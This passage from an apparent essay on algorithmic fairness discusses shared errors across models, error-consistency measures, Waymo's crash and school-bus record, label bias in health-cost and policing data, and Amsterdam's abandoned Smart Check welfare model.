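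In medicine, people sometimes share mistakes more often than machines do. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists judging images of skin were more likely than models to all be right or all be wrong about an image. But the models' results were more uniform in this way on darker skin than on lighter skin, which wasn't true of the dermatologists' results.

### Like cases under unjust conditions

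Much of the agreement between models concerns real differences in qualifications or risk. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that even accurate predictions can breach the maxim of treating like cases alike. They imagine a mortgage lender whose machine reliably predicts who will default. One applicant, A, is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple living in a district that lenders historically denied credit and that has underfunded schools and a polluting highway. The machine treats A, B and C the same as D, who presents the same risk of default but hasn't suffered comparable injustice.

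Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think it shouldn't, because A, B and C differ from D in a way that matters morally. Structural injustice, meaning institutions and social practices that systematically burden some groups, affects both the facts on their applications and their chance of default. Continuing injustice can therefore make a postcode an accurate predictor of default. They think a just procedure must take account of this when it decides which cases are similar. They also think the people who use the procedure must examine its outputs critically and gather more information when they are uncertain.

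Creel and Hellman's point that likeness depends on a purpose doesn't refute this argument, because Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach deny that profit may be the lender's only purpose. It is harder to say what the lender should do, since approving A could ruin her if she really can't repay. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws and institutions may often be better than adjusting an algorithm.

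Their argument also protects different people than Creel and Hellman's does. It gives no special protection to a borrower whose unusual trait is unconnected with injustice. She can still appeal to the ordinary maxim, since she is as reliable as the people the machine approves, but then her complaint is only that the machine is inaccurate.

### Whether variety would help

Every classifier handles some kind of case badly, so a ban on disadvantaging any kind of case would forbid every classifier. Creel and Hellman avoid this result because they object to exclusion across a sector, not to each mistake. A drawback of their view is that a lender's algorithm can become part of a wrong merely because competitors buy the same one. This makes it more natural to hold vendors and governments responsible than any single lender, and Creel and Hellman favour laws against one company's algorithms dominating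 a sector.

Critics also point out that human institutions share rules and prejudices. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Large organisations adopted formal procedures partly to stop outcomes from depending on which official handled a case, so they were trying to remove some of the variety that Creel and Hellman value. However, people who share a prejudice can still reach different verdicts on the same individual. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. The situation of an applicant facing such employers is closer to the second row of the table than to the third.

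Researchers can detect exclusion without knowing which trait causes it if they follow the same applicants across employers, as in the pymetrics study. Using varied models or some randomness could then reduce the exclusion, even if the trait is never identified. But a single employer sees only its own decisions, so it cannot follow applicants this way on its own.

Hedden and Raghavan's main objection is that using a variety of algorithms may not reduce exclusion at all. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, so variety only changes which ten. Even if all the firms use the same algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm may be hired by another, because whoever comes second at the first firm will be top of the list at the next. The objection is strong for jobs, as long as their number is fixed, but weaker for loans, because lenders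 can make more of them if they find more reliable borrowers.

A shared model may benefit some applicants. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the people who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the same candidates received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applicants who could apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made success about seven times as likely when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

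It still matters who is left out if the same people are left out every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new credentials and recent performance. That does little to help someone the model wrongly rejects because of a trait she can't identify, since she can't get the job where her performance would show the error.

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection may be that a shared algorithm learns too little. A program that always picks whoever it rates highest collects no evidence about whether it rated the others too low. In their simulations of repeated choices between two options of unknown quality, people who shared all their information were more likely to fail to identify the better option than people split into separate groups. Similarly, if all lenders refuse people with the unusual trait, they will never learn whether those people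 would repay.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether fairness requires giving more people a chance. The philosopher John Broome argued that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it. But job candidates differ in merit, so their claims are unequal. This argument doesn't apply to the refused borrower, whose claim is as strong as those of the reliable borrowers the machine approves.

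A single algorithm does have one practical advantage, because bias may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on the same ranking. If somebody discovered the unusual trait, correcting the shared algorithm once would help people with that trait at all ten lenders.

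## Whether machines harm different people: tests of perception and the record of driverless cars

The running example assumes that the humans and the machine share 20 of their mistakes. Laboratory tests can measure this kind of overlap because people and machines can judge the same cases. Researchers can't replay a road crash with a different driver, so they compare how often human drivers and machines harm each kind of road user.

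### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is error consistency, written κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two deciders agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. A κ of 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same cases.

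In the example, the humans and the machine both get 20 cases wrong and both get 860 right, so observed agreement is 0.88. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.852, which makes κ about 0.19. If the humans still make 100 mistakes and the machine 60, each value of κ corresponds to one number of newly wronged people:

| Mistakes in common | Newly wronged | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.08 |
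| 6 (chance) | 54 | 0 |
| 20 (the example) | 40 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.73 |

The highest possible value here is 0.73, because deciders with different totals can't make all the same mistakes.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used error consistency (κ) to compare people with image classifiers. In the experiment it analysed, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. On these pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Two classifiers of quite different design scored 0.711 with each other, sharing errors much as the lenders' models in the previous section did. More accurate classifiers did not make more human-like mistakes on these pictures, though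 they did on silhouettes.

Of the machine's 60 mistakes among the 1,000 people, about 49 would be new if it overlapped with the humans as little as ResNet-50 did, and about 30 would be new if it overlapped as much as one person does with another. So even a machine more accurate than the humans it replaced would wrong a fair number of people whom the humans would not have wronged.

The classifiers of 2020 are now old, and the researchers had picked unnatural pictures to bring out differences. *LAION-C* (2025) tested newer vision models on heavily distorted images and found a κ with people of between 0.15 and 0.45. With the example's totals, a κ of 0.15 would mean 43 newly wronged people, and a κ of 0.45 would mean 21. The images differ from those of 2020, so the higher values don't prove that models have become more human-like. Kelly and colleagues, who put elementary questions to models in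 2026, also showed that people and current models find different tasks hard.

### A comparison from breast screening

Medical screening gives a more practical test. In the PRAIM study, published in 2025, radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme examined the mammograms of more than 460,000 women and used AI software for just over half of them. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The software labelled some examinations as normal and raised an alert when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but it had rated the same examination highly suspicious.

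The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations the software had labelled normal, so the radiologists and the software missed cancers in different women. If the clinics had let the software clear every examination it labelled normal, they would have wronged 20 women whose cancers radiologists had caught.

The two numbers are not a fair comparison of software and radiologists, because the alert and the "normal" label used different cut-offs, and a radiologist who expects an alert may read less carefully. Neither count includes cancers that both missed. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

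### Detecting pedestrians

Critics have worried that driverless cars might overlook some kinds of pedestrian. Xinyue Li and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labelled people's age, sex and skin tone. The detectors missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points. An early version of the paper also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between dark-skinned and light-skinned people, but the later version emphasises age. There was less data on skin tone, with about 3,500 labels compared with 20,000 for age.

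This gap doesn't show that driverless cars hit children more often. The detectors were research models that examined single camera images. A car such as Waymo's also has laser and radar sensors, and it observes a pedestrian repeatedly as it approaches, so missing someone in one image need not lead to a crash. The gap also doesn't show that machines put children at a new disadvantage. Human drivers may overlook children more often than adults too, because children are small and parked cars hide them. A fair comparison would test people on the same scenes.

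### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is the only such company whose crash rates outsiders can calculate with any confidence, because it publishes how far its cars drive and most of its competitors don't. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. Most of its authors work for Waymo. The study sorts crashes into eleven types, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or two cars colliding at an intersection, and compares the rate of each type with a human benchmark.

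The benchmarks combine police crash records with official estimates of miles driven. They cover only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operated, which excluded freeways. The benchmarks for crashes with injuries also account for the 32% that people never report to the police. Because dense districts have more crashes, the benchmarks give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drove most.

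Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower than the benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Injury crashes were 92% lower for pedestrians and 82% lower for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The study found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

The company has since updated these figures. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Some of the results for injury crashes were:

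| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94% to 98%) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74% to 94%) |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63% to 92%) |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36% to 58%) |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the benchmark. Among crashes in which an airbag inflated, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions, with 13 expected, and 19 secondary crashes (those that follow from an earlier collision), with 30 expected. Neither difference was statistically significant. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

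On these figures, Waymo's cars resemble policy G, under which nobody's risk rose but some people gained more than others. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's. So people in the cars around a Waymo bear a larger share of the harm, although there is much less harm in total.

### What the insurers' researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with crashes over 222 billion miles driven by humans. The institute still had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no federal rule requires companies to report them.

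Crash reports are hard to compare because driverless-car companies must report scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, while drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes, from all companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They decided that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

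Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. Results for people outside cars were also uncertain, because Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian, one with a motorcyclist and three with cyclists. Its rate for cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be far lower or far higher than the human rate. The intervals for pedestrians and motorcyclists were also consistent with no difference.

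Kusano and colleagues found large reductions over a similar distance, and much of the disagreement seems to come from the human benchmarks. Waymo's latest benchmark implies about 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles, while IIHS counted 0.05 police-reported crashes with cyclists. For all injury crashes in Phoenix, Waymo's benchmark is 1.95 per million miles and IIHS's is 1.33, and Waymo's correction for unreported injuries can explain the whole gap. The gap is much larger in San Francisco (6.71 for Waymo and 1.27 for IIHS), where IIHS used the whole urban area while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive.

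Waymo's approach is sensible in principle, since dense districts have more cyclists. But a reader who distrusts a benchmark built largely by the company can apply IIHS's crash rates for human drivers to Waymo's 271 million miles. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians, 14 with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists. Waymo reports 7, 9 and 8 injury crashes, respectively. This comparison is rough, partly because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries. Only the difference for pedestrians is clearly too large to be chance, so the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer is stronger for pedestrians than for cyclists and motorcyclists.

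Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody in them when they crashed. Having fewer people in the cars is a benefit unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic, but it doesn't protect cyclists.

### Different crashes, and crashes at dusk

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids the problem of missing mileage by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. Jang compared crashes involving several companies' driverless cars between 2021 and 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Among driverless cars, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into the vehicle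 ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into it from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

Driverless cars crash differently from human drivers, but this difference can't show whether anyone's risk has risen. A type of crash can become a larger share of the total even while it becomes rarer, as rear-end crashes did for Waymo.

In an earlier study, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. They estimated that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but about 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. Their sample mixed driverless cars with partially automated ones whose drivers were supposed to stay alert, so the results are weak evidence about cars with no driver.

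Later evidence gives little support to the result on turning, at least for driverless cars. Jang found that turns across another vehicle's path were underrepresented, and Waymo's largest reduction was at intersections. But Jang warns that the studies address different questions and their results aren't directly comparable.

The result on dawn and dusk is harder to check, because Teoh and colleagues counted both as daylight. They found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's, but they had no figures for how far either drove in the dark. The gap may exist only because a taxi service is busier at night. If driverless cars do handle low sun or fading light badly, someone who walks to work at dawn could face a higher risk that would not show up in any published figure.

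### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, videos and bus cameras showed Waymo's cars breaking this rule in Atlanta and Austin. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. In one Austin case, a car moved off while a student was crossing.

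The Austin school district documented 19 violations and, according to an email from NHTSA, asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo told NHTSA it had finished updating its cars' software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the district had counted 23, Education Week (2026) reported. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, had by then begun its own inquiry.

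On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Some violations may have gone uncited, since someone has to notice a violation and issue the citation, but the lack of citations may also mean that later updates worked better.

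The regulator's finding that most of the incidents it counted came after the software fix shows that the fix didn't end the problem, but not whether it reduced it. The recall covered software that Waymo first released on 20 August 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. That leaves about three months before the fix and almost a year after it. Even if the fix had halved violations per mile, most could still have come later. The total number of incidents would help, but it is hidden from the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

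Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. Every year an association of state school transport directors asks bus drivers to count illegal passes on one day. Recent surveys imply roughly 40 million a year nationwide. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is around 12 illegal passes per million miles.

Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026. Even if they had driven only a quarter of that by the time the school district counted 23 violations, their rate would be about 4 per million miles. This comparison is crude, because the national figure is extrapolated from one day and the cameras in Austin may have missed some violations. But it gives no reason to think that Waymo's cars pass school buses more often than people do, and they may well do it less often.

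The total doesn't show which children are in danger, though an aggregationist would consider the matter nearly settled. With human drivers, the danger depends on who is driving, because a careful driver always stops for a bus and a careless one may not. When every car runs the same software, a flaw in how it treats buses can endanger a child whom most human drivers would have protected. This is a disadvantage by kind, since it depends on being near a stopped bus, and it also falls mainly on a social group, children.

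Crash statistics can miss all of this. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A car that passes a bus when no child is crossing does not add to the crash count, although it takes the same risk as one that hits somebody.

Other recalls concern recognisable kinds of situation. NHTSA records a 2026 recall of Waymo's cars because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo issued another because its cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. In both cases Waymo restricted where its cars could go while it worked on a remedy, which shows that a company can limit a known flaw without taking its cars off every road.

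### Why a better average may not be enough

The engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a driverless car can be safer than the average human driver and still not be acceptably safe, partly because it may transfer risk to vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 25 people in cars and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrians would be in greater danger, and most of them would get nothing in return. Berkey's principle of sharing the risks of the road equally would also count against these cars.

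Koopman and Widen also object to negligent driving. A court wouldn't excuse a person who ran a red light and hit someone just because they had avoided several other crashes that year. Koopman and Widen think the law should hold a computer driver to the same duty of care, judged by whether a competent and careful human would have avoided the harm. This standard gives newly wronged people a claim that a standard of average safety would not. It applies to the particular victim's case, and it compares the machine with a careful driver rather than with an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers.

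They would also require companies to fix recurring dangerous behaviour and follow engineering safety standards, whatever their overall crash rate. Recall law already works partly this way. NHTSA investigated Waymo over incidents involving school buses without first asking whether its cars were safer than people on average.

An aggregationist can object that such rules might keep a life-saving car off the road. If a fleet prevents 40 deaths a year, withdrawing it because of one recurring fault could lead to more deaths than the fault causes. The objection is strong against a ban, but much weaker against requiring a company to fix the fault or keep its cars away from bus stops at certain hours. Waymo's figures also don't show risk shifting from people in cars to people on foot, since the reductions it reports are larger for pedestrians than for people in rear-end crashes. Koopman and Widen's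 criterion matters more for companies that publish too little for anyone to check.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that human crash rates include those of impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe". They still defend the human average as a useful comparison because it reflects how people actually drive.

### What would show who is newly harmed

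The best evidence would come from replaying crashes with a different driver. Waymo has done this in one direction, replacing human drivers with its software in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations identify people who would not have been harmed if the software had been driving.

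To find the newly wronged, researchers would have to do the reverse and put a simulated human in the place of the Waymo car in each of its crashes. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. If an attentive person would also have hit the child, the child is not among the newly wronged. Waymo assesses its software using a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but the data it offers for download don't include replays of its own crashes with that model.

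Waymo publishes its mileage by area and a list of crashes that others can match to the federal records. But those records give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, and they don't include a victim's age or skin colour, so researchers can't tell from them whether the gap in detecting children carries over to the road. Even if the records included age, seven pedestrian injury crashes would be too few to compare children with adults.

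Waymo also combines the results of all its software releases, because splitting the miles by release would make each estimate less certain. But an update could cause new errors in one kind of situation, as replacing one image classifier with another did, without visibly changing the combined figures.

Descriptions of crashes are another weak point, because the companies write them. Jang used a language model to extract facts from these descriptions and checked its answers against coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified only 7 of these from the companies' wording. Companies also black out parts of many descriptions, and sometimes all of them.

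The most useful figures on the school buses would be how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered and how many they passed illegally, before and after each update. The cars' sensors presumably record most of this, but Waymo's public safety data cover only crashes.

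## Whether bias in training data can be removed

A carmaker can usually tell when its software has failed, because a serious crash is obvious. Courts, lenders and welfare offices have less evidence of when their models fail. They train these models on records of what officials noticed, decided or spent, and those records can be wrong more often about some people than about others. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that computer scientists have spent a decade developing ways to measure and reduce such bias. How well these methods work depends on how the bias got into the data and on what else the developer knows.

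### How a model can fit its data perfectly and still be biased

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 10,000 people, and 10% of each group commit an offence during the year. The police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they detect more of its offences.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Share the police detect | 50% | 25% |
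| Offenders in the records | 500 (5%) | 250 (2.5%) |

A model that fits these records perfectly predicts a 5% risk for members of group A and a 2.5% risk for members of group B. It rates group A as twice as risky, although the two groups offend equally often. This is label bias, a systematic gap between the recorded outcome (detected offences) and the outcome the police want to predict (offences).

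Developers usually test a model on records that they held back from training. Here the model passes, because 5% of group A and 2.5% of group B have an offence in the held-back records too, as it predicted. Collecting more records in the same way would only reproduce this ratio. Buyl and De Bie (2022) use arrest data to argue, in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, that without an unbiased record of who committed crimes, nobody can properly measure a model's accuracy or the error rates that many statistical criteria of fairness compare.

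Dividing each group's recorded offending rate by its detection rate would remove the bias, since 5% / 0.5 and 2.5% / 0.25 both equal 10%. But the records don't contain the detection rates, and other combinations of offending and detection rates could produce the same records. If the police detected half of all offences in both groups, and 10% of group A but 5% of group B offended, the records would still show 5% and 2.5%. The model's estimate that group A is twice as risky would then be correct. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires evidence from outside the police records, such as surveys that ask people which crimes they have suffered.

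Bias also enters when some people hardly appear in the data. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error. If only 20 of a lender's 10,000 past borrowers had the unusual trait, a model that got half of them wrong would lose just 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so training would do little to correct it. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, give the example of a face recognition program whose training images are more than half white, although white people make up 10% to 25% of the world's population. They recommend gathering a more representative set or using the program only for the people its data represent. This may be the easiest kind of data bias to fix, provided somebody notices which people are underrepresented.

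Other gaps result from the decisions themselves. A lender can't see whether the people it refuses would have repaid, just as the researchers in the bail study couldn't see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. When the lender refuses a reliable borrower, its records show the refusal but not that it was a mistake, so retraining on next year's records can't correct the model's error. The lender could fill the gap by approving a random few of the applicants the model would refuse, but some of them would default.

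Deleting a sensitive attribute rarely solves the problem, because other facts carry much of the same information. Suppose the police remove group membership from the data but keep addresses, and that 90% of group A live in the north of the city and 90% of group B in the south. The model now gives northerners a risk of 4.75% and southerners 2.75%. The average rating is still 4.55% for group A and 2.95% for group B, so deletion has closed only about a third of the gap. It has also removed the information needed to measure the rest. Almost all methods of measuring and reducing bias require such data, as Buyl and De Bie point out, and people who have suffered discrimination may have good reason not to disclose it.

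The system's own decisions can then make the records worse. Suppose the police respond to the ratings by moving a fifth of group B's patrols to group A, and that detection changes in proportion. They now detect 55% of the offences in group A and 20% of those in group B, so a retrained model rates group A as 2.75 times as risky. After a second such move, the ratio is about 3.7, although only the police have changed their behaviour. Even if they had kept patrolling in the original two-to-one ratio, the new records would still have seemed to justify it.

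### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of label bias comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The program didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and did so about equally well for both groups.

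The hospital wanted to find the patients who needed help most, but cost was a poor measure of need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score threshold for automatic enrolment in the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that treating equally ill patients the same would have raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

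They then trained new models on the same kind of records but changed what the models predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when a model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, they also tried a model that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

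The repair was possible because the hospital had a second record, of diagnoses and test results, that reflected patients' needs more closely. Even that record may understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because some of their illnesses are undiagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues could therefore show that the new target was much better than the old one, but not that it was free of bias.

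In response to the study, New York's regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, for evidence that the program didn't discriminate. In 2024 a federal rule gave hospitals and insurers that receive federal money until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The rule thus directs attention to a tool's inputs, but the fault in the 2019 case was in what the tool predicted, so checking its inputs for race would have missed it.

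### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam's welfare office took more care than most to keep bias out of a model. It had a warning in the scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021. The authorities had used an algorithm to build risk profiles and then wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, many of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of Smart Check, a model the city began designing in 2019 to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. The account is based on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Caseworkers sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes without warning. More than half of these investigations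 found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and be right more often. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It also chose a type of model that let staff trace predictions to particular facts. The city had less control over the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations of people whom somebody already suspected. The labels were investigators' opinions, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted they were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were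 labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

In 2022 the city tried the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Experts examined the flagged cases to see which flags were justified, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model differed greatly by nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
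| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It could also calculate that measure without knowing the truth about applications that nobody investigated. By the same measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

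The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Replacing them with the first model would therefore have shifted wrongful flags from women to men and from Dutch nationals to foreign nationals.

To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data, making some records count for more than others. Suppose, for example, that investigators had found problems in 40 of 100 applications from Western nationals and in 60 of 100 from non-Western nationals. The city could count each of those 40 as 1.25 records and each of those 60 as 0.83. Among the applications without problems, it would count each Western one as 0.83 and each non-Western one as 1.25. In the weighted data, half of each group's applications would have problems.

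Reweighting therefore replaces a recorded difference with the assumption that the groups are alike. For the two groups of 10,000 people, this corrects the data if prejudiced investigators caused detection rates to differ, but it teaches the model something false if offending rates differ, and the records look the same in both cases.

Reweighting worked by the city's chosen measure, making Western and non-Western applicants about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model, said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city hadn't tried to correct the bias against men. Lighthouse Reports also found that reweighting had widened the gap in how often a flag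 was wrong, and had made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the share of flags that were justified hardly improved. But according to the city's own summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which a direct comparison would require.

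The model flagged too many people because problems were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants, which made the score at which it flagged people too low. The city could have raised that score. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women and 10% of all applicants were wrongly flagged, a gap of 22% would mean about 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The way the city measured wrong flags may also have been biased. It could identify them only by asking its investigators, and if they cleared Dutch women more readily than foreign men, more of the flags on Dutch women would count as mistakes regardless of what the model did.

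In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. The council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model.

Other people had opposed it from the start. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 that examining everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, argued that reweighting by nationality couldn't guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postcodes. Arithmetic supports his argument, because ten yes-or-no traits divide people into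 1,024 combinations, and a pilot with 1,600 applicants has fewer than two people for each on average.

Bias remained after Amsterdam stopped the model, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city also repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that de Zwart's concerns about layers of hidden bias apply to caseworkers too.

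In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink accepted that people are biased. The letter explains that a second official checks every decision, and it announces a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often people whom nobody suspects have made errors, which Smart Check's training data did not record.

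### Language models and the people who learn from them

Amsterdam could reweight its data because it had 3,400 records, each with a known outcome. A large language model learns from trillions of words, and nobody has labelled the prejudices in them. Developers mostly rely instead on post-training, which rewards the model for acceptable answers. This has greatly reduced openly prejudiced statements but has had less effect on the underlying associations.

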